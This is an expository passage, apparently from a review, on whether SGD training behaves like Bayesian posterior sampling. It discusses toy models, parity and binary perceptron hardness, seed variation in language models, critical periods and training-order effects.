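where L is the lowest average loss in the region and k is roughly constant and includes the effect of the prior. The penalty for a high loss grows exponentially with n, but the penalty for a high λ grows much more slowly. With few examples, the posterior may therefore favor a region with a low λ even if it fits the data less well. As n increases, the posterior can switch abruptly to a region with a lower loss and a higher λ.

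### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) looked for such switches in a network small enough to analyze almost completely. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and reconstruct all six from them. Its weights assign each input an arrow in the plane, and at many points where the gradient is zero, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5.

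Chen and colleagues used these values and an estimate of k to calculate that the two shapes should be equally probable at about 600 examples. The same formula gives odds of about six to one in favor of the pentagon at 500 examples and in favor of the hexagon at 700. When they drew samples from the posterior, the more probable shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.

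They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. In some runs the loss stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The loss at each level stretch matched that of a known shape, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis proposes that whenever training jumps from one shape to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some point as the number of examples grows. Their calculations supported this for most of the jumps and were inconclusive for two.

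The converse did not hold in their experiments. SGD never jumped from a pentagon to a hexagon, although with 1,000 examples the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon under the formula. They note that the jump might still happen very rarely, for instance if a high barrier separates the two shapes.

These experiments show that SGD can stay at a shape that has almost no posterior probability left, and that SGD and the posterior can produce the same set of shapes at different frequencies. But they do not directly test the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, because the runs did not start from a usual initialization distribution. Chen and colleagues started some runs near a four-sided shape, to see more jumps, and others from samples of the posterior for 100 examples.

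### SGD as diffusion

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses λ to derive a relation between SGD and the posterior.

They start from the observation that late in training, the weights drift away from their starting point more slowly than in an ordinary random walk. They compare this to water seeping through a porous material, where narrow channels and dead ends slow the flow. From a model of this kind, they derive the distribution in which the weights eventually settle within a region:

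p(w) ∝ e^(−γL(w)/D), where D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s)

Here L is the average training loss, γ is the strength of the gradient's pull, and D is the strength of the random motion. ξ is the length scale over which small irregularities in the loss are averaged out, and s measures how quickly SGD spreads through the low-loss weights. With m training examples, the data contribute a factor of e^(−mL(w)) to the posterior. Apart from the prior, SGD therefore behaves like posterior sampling at a temperature of mD/γ, which depends on λ and on how easily SGD can move through the region.

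The derivation assumes large batches, small steps and a λ that is nearly constant within the region. It also assumes that SGD settles into a stable distribution. Hennick and De Baerdemacker added "if it exists" to their claim about this distribution in the abstract of the conference version.

A further assumption, that the noise is about equally strong in every direction, is harder to accept. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify it by proving that the differences between directions vanish as the steps get smaller or the batches larger, but they vanish only because all the noise does. If the noise is 10⁻⁶ in one direction and 10⁻⁸ in another, the difference is tiny, but the first is still 100 times as strong. Such ratios determine the shape of the final distribution in the calculation by Mandt and colleagues.

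Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their result explains the match that Mingard and colleagues found. But like the theory of Mandt and colleagues, it describes how the weights spread out within one region after a long time, not which function training reaches. The distribution the weights settle into also doesn't include the prior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker add the prior afterward and allow any choice, so the initialization distribution plays no special role.

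In their experiments, the slow drift fit the data well for several image networks and small language models. They tested the relation to the posterior on a much smaller problem, separating 512 points that form two interlocking crescents. They trained a network from 500 random starts, grouped the solutions into clusters, and used Langevin dynamics to estimate each cluster's posterior probability. SGD put more probability on one cluster than the posterior did. After they corrected for the temperature, the two distributions were almost the same, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

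However, they chose ξ = 0.5 because it made the theory fit the SGD results best. With this value and s fixed, D increases with λ in the formula, although their text describes the opposite relation. They also started the Langevin sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, so the comparison can't test whether the posterior has much of its probability in regions that SGD never reaches.

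## Parities and binary perceptrons, where good solutions are hard to reach

Random sampling conditioned on fitting the data does not depend on how hard a solution is to find. Guess and Check returns a network that fits even if that takes 10³⁰⁰ draws, but gradient descent has to reach one through small changes to the weights. The two methods can therefore give different results on problems where the data determine a good solution but don't guide a search toward it. Parity and the binary perceptron are the standard examples.

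### What the data determine

In a parity problem, each input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset S of the bits contains an odd number of ones. If S is the first, third and fourth of five bits, the string 10110 has three ones in S, so its label is odd. Changing any one of those three bits flips the label, and the other two bits don't affect it.

Only slightly more than d random examples are usually needed to determine the subset, because each example gives a linear equation in d unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds the subset quickly.

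Random sampling of networks also works, though it needs more examples. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that one hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLUs can compute any parity of |S| bits. For 50 bits, that makes 51 hidden units and 2,652 weights and constant terms. Small integers are enough, so at 8 bits each the whole network takes B = 21,216 bits. If all settings are equally likely, the parity has a prior probability of at least 2^(−B), and the counting bound for matrix factorization and similar models gives

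m ≈ B ln 2 / ε

With ε = 0.1, about 147,000 examples suffice, although Guess and Check might need 10^6,387 draws.

SGD fails on this kind of problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks with 10d hidden ReLUs on the parity of a random subset of d bits (*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, 2017). At around d = 30, accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train.

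That failure alone doesn't contradict the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, which concerns only runs that fit the training data. A network of 21,216 bits can't memorize 147,000 arbitrary labels, so if SGD doesn't find the parity, it never reaches zero errors, and Mingard and colleagues would have discarded the run. With that many examples, a classical theorem makes it almost certain that every setting of this network that fits them has an error below 10 percent, however it is found.

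A wider network changes this. With 10,000 hidden units, it has 520,001 weights and constant terms, probably enough to memorize the labels of the roughly 280,000 examples that the narrow-teacher bound of Buzaglo and colleagues requires for an error below 25 percent. SGD would then probably fit the training set but do no better than chance on new inputs, while nearly all posterior samples would get at least three-quarters of them right. This prediction combines a calculation with a guess about SGD and is not a published experimental result. If the guess is right, even the volume hypothesis fails to explain what SGD does here.

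### Why gradients carry almost no signal

If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. Any two different subsets give labels that agree on exactly half of all inputs. Someone who has guessed 49 of 50 hidden bits correctly therefore predicts the label correctly half the time, the same as someone who has guessed none. Accuracy doesn't improve until every bit is right, so it can't guide a search.

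Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a corresponding bound for gradients. Fix the network's weights, let the target range over all 2^d parities, and measure how much the gradient varies from one target to another. The variance is at most

G² / 2^d

where G limits how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. The gradient reveals the target only through correlations between the labels and quantities computed from the input. The squared correlations of any one such quantity with all 2^d parities add up to a fixed total, so on average each parity gets a tiny share.

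With d = 30, the gradient typically differs between targets by at most about G/32,768. An average over m examples has a random error of order 1/√m, so detecting a difference this small takes about a billion examples per step. The bound holds for every architecture, so adding layers doesn't help. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this approach to families of functions that are only almost pairwise independent.

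*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that more training data can make parity harder for gradient methods. A large sample averages away the chance correlations that distinguish one target from another. Extra examples only strengthen the guarantee for random sampling.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent fails to learn random parities even with a free choice of starting weights. Their theorem covers networks whose size grows polynomially with the number of input bits n. It allows up to 2^(n/10) steps, which would be about 10³⁰ at n = 1,000, and requires random noise with a variance of only 2^(−n/10) in each step. For large enough n, accuracy on a random parity can't exceed 50 percent by more than 2^(−n/10).

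The exception is SGD that uses one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon constructed networks whose starting weights make the SGD updates carry out another algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. These networks can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The gradient on a single example preserves details that averaging over a large batch would destroy.

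These networks are contrived, but the Bayesian sampling hypothesis fails completely for them. Their initialization distribution contains only one network, as in Skalse's example where all weights start at zero. Random sampling can therefore only return that network's function, while SGD learns whichever parity produced the labels.

Older results show that a method fails on some parities, or on most. Until recently, the theory didn't explain why networks with ordinary random starting weights also fail on one particular parity, such as that of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir explained this failure for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with Gaussian noise on a loss that rewards correlation with the label. They showed that any real progress takes a number of steps exponential in |S|.

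The theorem's constants are large. With 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden units, noise of standard deviation 1 and a million steps, it applies only to subsets of about 2,400 bits or more, although training fails in experiments at around 30. The paper also points out that the gradient can be much larger at special weight settings, such as when a unit has equal weights on the hidden subset and zero elsewhere. Random weights are almost never close to such a setting.

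Their algorithm is a form of Langevin dynamics, so parity is also an example of how long Langevin dynamics can take to sample from a posterior.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped network for the parity of all n bits and finds no spurious local minima of the usual kind blocking the way to a solution. A downhill path exists even from a half-learned state, but it is so flat at first that gradient descent would have great difficulty following it.

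### Short parities

Gradient methods can learn a parity of a few bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10 to 30, with fresh examples at every step. For each combination of settings, some step size led to perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of input bits and k is the number of bits in the parity.

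The first gradient can guide the search by showing which bits matter, even when the network is too small to compute their parity. Suppose the label is the parity of a hidden pair among five bits, and the network is a single ReLU whose weights all start at 1. With a loss that rewards correlation, a gradient step of size η adds 3η/16 to each weight on the hidden pair and subtracts η/16 from each of the other three. For k hidden bits out of n, the difference between the two updates shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With 50 bits, that is about 2,500 examples for k = 3 and 2 × 10¹⁵ for k = 10.

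The data determine the answer far sooner. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, and each random example eliminates half of the wrong ones. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong choice remains is below 2 percent.

Barak and colleagues argue that SGD is not searching at random, although accuracy stays at chance for most of a run and then rises suddenly, as it would in a random search. A random search would be most likely to succeed at the very beginning, but none of a million runs succeeded early. Runs that started from the same weights but used different batches also took similar amounts of time. The weights on the hidden bits were growing throughout, although neither loss nor accuracy showed it.

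In the experiments with unlimited fresh examples, SGD and the posterior agree on the final function because only the parity continues to fit. With a small, fixed training set, the networks often showed grokking, meaning they memorized the training examples first and learned the parity later. A researcher who stopped at the first pass without errors, as Mingard and colleagues usually did, would record the memorizing function instead of the parity. Barak and colleagues penalized large weights in these runs, so the delay may not occur in the same way without the penalty.

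Noise makes the search hard for other algorithms too. Gaussian elimination fails if a small fraction of the labels are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns noisy parities in subexponential time, which is still slower than polynomial. The security of several cryptographic schemes depends on this problem being hard. Yet a posterior that accounts for the noise would concentrate on the correct subset after a modest number of examples. Unless those schemes are insecure, no practical training method can match such a posterior on every problem.

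### Staircases

A long parity is much easier to learn if the target also contains shorter ones, as in the staircase functions that Göring and colleagues used, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can find x₁ from its direct correlation with the label. Once a hidden unit computes x₁, the next term is just the product of that unit's output and x₂, and the network can build up to the longest term in the same way.

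Suppose the longest term has 10 bits out of 100. Without the shorter terms, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible subsets, and the gradient gives almost no information about which is right. With the shorter terms, the network has to find only one new bit at a time, from at most 100 candidates at each step and 955 over all ten steps.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, proved that networks with a certain regular design learn such functions in polynomial time. Their proof applies to a training method that trains one layer at a time and updates single weights, but in experiments ordinary residual networks also learned these functions with SGD.

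The shorter terms need not help a random sampler. Suppose a network of B bits can represent both the staircase and its longest term alone. The guarantee B ln 2 / ε is the same for both, but only the staircase has shorter terms that gradient descent can learn first. Whether training reaches a solution therefore depends on the loss landscape between the starting weights and that solution, which can't be determined from the solution's prior probability or its fit to the data.

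This differs from the kind of path dependence where different runs give different results, because every run might go through the same steps in the same order. If so, an observer could reliably predict the outcome, but would need to know which features the network can learn first.

Simple terms in a function help a network learn a hard term only if they help reveal which bits the hard term multiplies. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a function that contains each bit as a separate term and the product of half the bits. The network can easily learn the single-bit terms, but they don't reveal which half to multiply, so the final step is still to learn a long parity.

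People can also make parities easier to learn by supplying intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k images of a line, each sloping up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. Training on the parity alone was much slower than training on both the parity and the slope of each image, and as k grew, training on the parity alone stopped making progress. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain of three-bit parities in which revealing an intermediate bit leaves a two-bit parity. According to a conjecture it cites, ordinary networks need on the order of d^(k−1) steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d inputs. With 1,000 inputs, revealing the bit would therefore reduce the number of steps from a million to a thousand, up to constant factors.

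### Isolated solutions of the binary perceptron

A perceptron is a single unit that classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum. In the binary perceptron, each of the n weights is +1 or −1. The basic problem is to find weights that correctly classify αn random inputs with random labels. Solutions exist up to a density α of about 0.833 examples per weight.

Physicists predicted in 1989 that almost all solutions lie far apart. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021) proved this, under a technical assumption, for an easier version in which the weighted sum must fall within a symmetric range. The proof relies on the number of solutions staying close to its average over random datasets, which isn't true of the original problem. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, used a less precise count and proved the prediction for the original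 problem too, at every density. With high probability, all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions differ from every other solution in at least a fixed share of the weights.

Isolation arises because, with n weights, about √n of the examples are only just on the correct side. Flipping one weight changes every weighted sum, which could push any of these examples to the wrong side. With 10,000 weights, there are about 100 such examples. If a flip spoils each one independently with probability one-half, the chance that it spoils none is about 10⁻³⁰, so it is very unlikely that any of the 10,000 possible flips gives another solution.

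Simple algorithms solve the problem at low densities, even though isolated solutions should be hard to find. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) proposed that these algorithms succeed because there are also dense regions of solutions, which hold a negligible share of the total but are easy for simple learning rules to find. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that at low density a rare connected cluster stretches across almost the whole space, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. At high densities the known efficient algorithms fail, and *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) gives conditions under which the arrangement of solutions rules out a wide class of efficient algorithms.

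Gong and Li combined their theorem with another recent result to show that stable algorithms, those whose output changes little when the data change slightly, cannot avoid this bias toward rare solutions. For Gaussian inputs, any stable algorithm that reliably succeeds almost always returns a solution with close neighbors, which a solution drawn at random from all solutions almost never has.

If SGD is stable in this sense, it can't match the posterior here, and the mismatch grows without limit as n increases. Comparing functions instead of weights changes little, because with an odd number of weights any two different settings disagree on some input. But Gong and Li don't include SGD in their examples of stable algorithms, and two solutions may still agree on a small set of test inputs.

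### Counting solutions when there is a rule to learn

Random labels leave nothing to generalize, so isolation alone says nothing about test accuracy. For that, suppose a "teacher" perceptron with 1,000 binary weights labels random Gaussian inputs. A "student" with different weights mislabels a share of inputs that depends on how many weights are wrong. Multiplying the number of such students by the chance that one fits all the examples gives the expected number that fit:

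| Wrong weights | Inputs mislabeled | Students | Expected to fit 500 examples | Expected to fit 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 3 × 10²³ | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 | 20% | 6 × 10¹³⁹ | 10⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 500 | 50% | 3 × 10²⁹⁹ | 10¹⁴⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵² |

With 500 examples, a huge number of good students fit the examples, but far more bad ones do, so a random draw is almost certain to be bad. An algorithm that favors an unusual region could do much better. *Subdominant Dense Clusters* reports that solutions in dense regions generalize better than typical ones. This may help explain why gradient descent beat random sampling in the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, although nobody has shown that their trained networks lie in such regions.

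With 1,500 examples, the teacher is almost certainly the only solution left. Random sampling would return it and make no mistakes, while a practical algorithm might never find it. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in two-layer networks with binary weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk designed to sample the posterior, did worse in a hard phase than the theory predicts for the posterior.

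So the mismatch can favor either method, depending on the amount of data. Ordinary networks have continuous weights, which can nearly always be changed slightly without changing how the network classifies any training example, so their solutions can't be isolated in the same way. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same combination of isolated solutions and rare dense regions when each weight was limited to several values.

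### Are natural data different?

A defender of the Bayesian sampling hypothesis can reply that natural data are very different from parities. Changing one pixel of a photograph rarely changes what it shows, and small groups of pixels correlate with the label. Theorems about random parities don't rule out that most targets people care about are easy to learn.

Parities become easier to learn when the inputs are less uniform. If each bit is a one only 10 percent of the time, the label of a ten-bit parity has a covariance of about 0.05 with each hidden bit (in the +1 and −1 notation) and zero covariance with the other bits. A few thousand examples are enough to pick out the hidden bits. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently under favorable input distributions.

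The reply is convincing for digits and clothing, where Mingard and colleagues made their comparisons. But it adds a condition to the hypothesis. A target must have a high enough prior probability, and gradient descent must also be able to reach it. We can't tell from the function prior whether a target is reachable. Our impression that targets usually are may also be biased, since tasks that networks fail to learn attract less attention.

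Tasks that require many dependent steps are more doubtful cases, because an early mistake can reverse the answer and a partly correct procedure may do no better than guessing. Barak and colleagues leave open how much language processing and program synthesis tasks involve searches like the one for a hidden parity.

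## Repeated and reordered training of language models

Language models are too large for anyone to sample their posterior, so nobody can directly check whether training matches it. But researchers can train the same model many times and see how much the results vary, or reorder the data and see whether the results change.

### What a fair test needs

Differences between runs with different random seeds are consistent with the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, since independent posterior samples differ too. (The seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data.) Evidence against the hypothesis would be outcome frequencies that depart from the posterior. If the posterior is unknown, researchers can instead test whether the frequencies change with the order of the data, which doesn't affect the posterior.

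This reasoning also works for language models, although no model predicts every word of its training text. The posterior weights each function by the probability it gives to the text, instead of excluding functions that make errors. That probability is a product with one factor per document, so the order of the documents does not change it.

The final models must also still fit all the data. Suppose a linear model has two weights that start at zero. Example A requires w₁ = 1 and example B requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, so only (1, 1) fits both. Training to convergence on A and then on B leads to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0.5), which no longer fits A, so the posterior excludes it. Training on B first leads to (1, 1), which already fits A, so training on A then changes nothing. The order matters here only because the first run stopped fitting A. If the first run keeps alternating between the examples,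 its remaining error halves in each round and it approaches (1, 1) too.

A test also needs many runs. Suppose a model learns some rule in 50 percent of runs under one order and 20 percent under another. Chance could easily produce this gap with ten runs per order, but almost never with 100. To rule out that gradient descent matches random sampling to within a factor of ten, a function's frequencies under the two orders must differ by more than a factor of 100, for example 95 percent against 0.5 percent.

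### Same data, different seeds

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same training set, MNLI. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied. On held-out MNLI examples, the models' accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of examples on average.

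The models differed much more on HANS, a test set of sentences on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for matching words will predict that it does. Accuracy on swaps of this kind ranged from 0 to 66 percent, with a mean of 19. All the models did badly on similar sentences in the passive voice, where none scored above 4 percent.

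McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that attract the model equally, so which one it reaches is essentially arbitrary. This is compatible with posterior sampling if MNLI does little to rule out functions that treat swapped sentences differently. The study doesn't measure the posterior or the effect of a particular training data order, so it doesn't meet the test.

It's also unclear what the hypothesis would predict for fine-tuning. In the initialization distribution, the pretrained BERT is fixed and only the classifier is random. Guess and Check would therefore draw new classifiers without changing BERT, whereas fine-tuning changes all of BERT's weights. Testing the hypothesis for the whole process would require repeating the pretraining as well.

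The study does show that a match on familiar inputs, such as the test digits Mingard and colleagues used, can reveal very little. The BERT models would have looked nearly interchangeable on such inputs.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss through weight space connects them. These groups were essentially the same as the ones they got from HANS scores. Training therefore ends in one of several separate regions, but random sampling could do that too, with the probability of landing in each region proportional to its volume.

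Some apparent differences between seeds are noise from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution the test set came from. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models.

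van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining itself. They trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and had ten runs for each size, including the original Pythia models. The seed changed both the starting weights and the makeup of the batches, while the source text stayed the same. Accuracy, internal representations and the timing of learning phases were largely consistent across seeds.

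Individual answers were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally likely answers, two unrelated models would agree on 25 percent of questions, and a score of 0.5 would mean agreement on 62.5 percent. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, possibly because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

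Two of the ten runs at the largest size did much worse than the rest after sudden jumps in their loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identified the same two runs by comparing the models' predictions. Statistics of the weights showed that both runs had departed from the usual training trajectory long before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance. These results bear on whether a model that stays predictable over the course of a run also varies more between runs, a question Hebbar and Hubinger raise in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. Most runs of these models ended with similar scores, but the exceptions were hard to predict from an early checkpoint.

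Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models trained with different seeds converge sharply early in training, then diverge, then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never did. One would expect the late convergence if training sampled from the posterior, which concentrates on fewer functions as data accumulate.

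Small differences in loss could in principle provide a much stricter test. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-weight model under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 with different starting weights, 0.0072 with different data orders, and 0.0082 with both, so changing only the order produced about as much variation as changing both. If the training losses also differ by about 0.008 per token, the better model assigns the 200-million-token training set about 10^700,000 times as much probability.

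The posterior would therefore almost never produce the worse model unless the region around it had about 10^700,000 times the volume of the region around the better one. Such a ratio is conceivable, since Scherlis and Belrose estimated a volume of around 10^−360,000,000 for the smaller Pythia model. Nobody has measured volumes accurately enough to tell whether a difference in volume cancels the difference in fit.

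### Abilities that only some runs learn

Hundreds of training runs can reveal that results from different seeds form clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 seeds per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of models generalized well and another did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump in ability, even though only the probability of success had changed.

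They found a similar split in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU data, most runs scored near zero because they didn't give valid answers. With 10 percent, some runs stayed near zero and others reached at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around 25 percent or higher. A model three times as large did so with 10 percent MMLU data.

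On a grammar task, neither more data nor a larger model made every run learn the same rule. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, as English does. The other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With six layers, most of the 80 runs learned the English rule and scored 100 percent on new sentences, while some learned the other rule and scored zero. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently. Adding sentences with nested clauses to the training data made the English rule more common, but some runs learned the wrong rule even when the training set contained only such sentences.

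None of this meets the test, because changing the mixture of data also changes the posterior. But the grammar task comes close to the right experiment. The 80 runs give an estimate of how often training finds each rule, and the comparison only lacks a posterior estimate for the same small model. Each run tends to get nearly every test sentence right or nearly every one wrong, so mistakes on different sentences are strongly correlated. A match between the two estimates therefore couldn't result from similar error rates on a few hard inputs, as it might on the digits.

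### Critical periods and warm starts

The most direct evidence that training history affects the final network comes from image classifiers. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred all the CIFAR-10 training images at the start of training, as a cataract would. They then trained every network for another 160 passes on clear images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final network made up to three times as many errors as one that had never seen blurred images.

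This comparison alone doesn't meet the test, because the networks with longer blur also saw more blurred images. In another experiment, the researchers kept the blur at 40 passes and varied only when it began. The blur did the most damage when it began around the 30th pass, and little or none when it began much later. Forgetting would produce the opposite pattern, because a network with late blur has less time to recover. If the total training is the same, the posterior is too, so the difference must come from timing.

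The effect also appeared with Adam and with a constant step size, and it was larger in deeper networks, but it depended on the kind of damage. Networks recovered fully after a period of upside-down images or shuffled label names, and replacing the images with noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that there is no fine detail to use, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

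Whether the effect refutes a match "to first order" depends on how much accuracy varies between runs. If the networks with early blur and those with late blur never overlap in accuracy, then each kind of training produces functions that the other almost never produces. If they overlap substantially, a threefold difference in average error could still be compatible with agreement to within a factor of ten.

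Ash and Adams came closer to a clean test in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). They trained a residual network to convergence on part of CIFAR-10, then continued training it on the whole training set. This network generalized worse than one trained on the whole set from new random weights. The posterior is the same for both networks, because it does not depend on how often training used each example. So if both networks fit the whole set, at least one of the two training procedures does not sample from the posterior.

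Training to convergence didn't remove the gap. The gap was smaller when the first round included most of the data, and it closed when the researchers scaled down all the weights and added noise before the second round. To close the gap, the network apparently has to lose some of what it learned in the first round.

A warm start would make no difference in the linear models where gradient descent gives exact posterior samples by moving to the nearest solution. Moving to the nearest point that fits half the data, then to the nearest that fits all of it, leads to the same weights as moving directly to the nearest point that fits all the data. The gap must therefore come from something these models lack, such as several layers of adjustable weights. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks with several layers but no activation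 functions, so depth alone is enough for a related effect.

### Curricula and training stages

Language models can also learn from data in separate stages, but they often forget what they learned in the first. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) compared models that learned German or Finnish before English with models that learned both languages together. After 48 passes through the data for each language, both groups performed similarly in English. The models trained in sequence had lost much of their first language, even when they had trained on it for longer. The hypothesis concerns networks that fit all their training data, and these models no longer did, so their forgetting isn't evidence for or against it.

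A curriculum sorts examples, usually from easy to hard. For each of three curricula, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data used up to the best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained again. The ordered runs did better than the shuffled ones. Both used the same data, as the question requires, but picking each curriculum's best checkpoint favors the ordered run if luck contributed to the peak. The paper also compares benchmark scores, not how often different outcomes occur.

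*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found less of an effect. Pythia models trained on the same text sequences, either in random order or under one of three linguistic curricula, all went through the same learning phases in the same order, though they spent different amounts of time in each. In smaller models, random order led to noisier gradients and more instability late in training, but the differences narrowed with scale. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that larger models are less sensitive to what they learn first. In one experiment, networks of various widths first trained on images with random labels, which taught them little of use for the real task, and this hurt the wider networks less.

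Studies of when to add a kind of data tend to vary the amount as well as the timing. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that including reasoning examples in pretraining, not just in fine-tuning, gave models a 19 percent lead on expert-level benchmarks, and that later training did not erase this lead. Part of the lead could come from the extra data, unless the other models saw just as many reasoning examples.

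*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the point at which safety data first appeared. With ordinary sampling of the model's outputs, the safest base models were those whose safety data began 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining. With a decoding method that steers away from unsafe text, the earliest start worked best. A later start may also mean less safety data, but the amount of data alone would hardly explain why starting partway through produced safer models than starting immediately. Because the ranking reversed with the decoding method, these results don't establish that one schedule produces a safer model in general.

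Enough further training can remove a stage effect. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model lacks basic retrieval and reasoning skills after pretraining, fine-tuning can add them only if it lasts about as long as pretraining. An earlier part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), trained models on invented biographies and then on questions about half of the people. The models had memorized every biography but mostly failed to answer questions about the other half, with 33 percent right in the best case, birth dates. Adding varied versions of each biography to the pretraining data improved the answers, but it also changed the data and therefore the posterior.

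### Traces of the order in the weights

Even two steps of gradient descent depend on their order. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) gives the difference between taking a step on source A and then one on B, and taking them the other way round:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here g is the gradient on a source and H is its curvature matrix, which determines how the gradient changes as the weights move. In the earlier two-weight example, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, training on A then B moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.29, 0.19), while training on B then A moves them to (0.28, 0.20). The difference is small because it depends on the square of the step size.

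Momentum carries part of each update over into later steps, which makes the order of the batches matter more. At a typical setting of 0.9, a batch eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it does in its own step. When training stops, the last batch has had only a tenth of its full effect, so swapping it with an early batch changes the result in proportion to the step size. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) cites measurements by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis in which the sensitivity to order fell sharply when they reset the optimizer's memory.

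*Commutator Memory* (2026) used the formula to infer the training order from finished models. Given two copies of a language model trained on the same two sources in opposite orders, the method identified which was which in 92 percent of cases across four models, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The order therefore leaves a trace in the weights, though it fades with further training. Such a trace doesn't imply that the order changes how often training produces each function.

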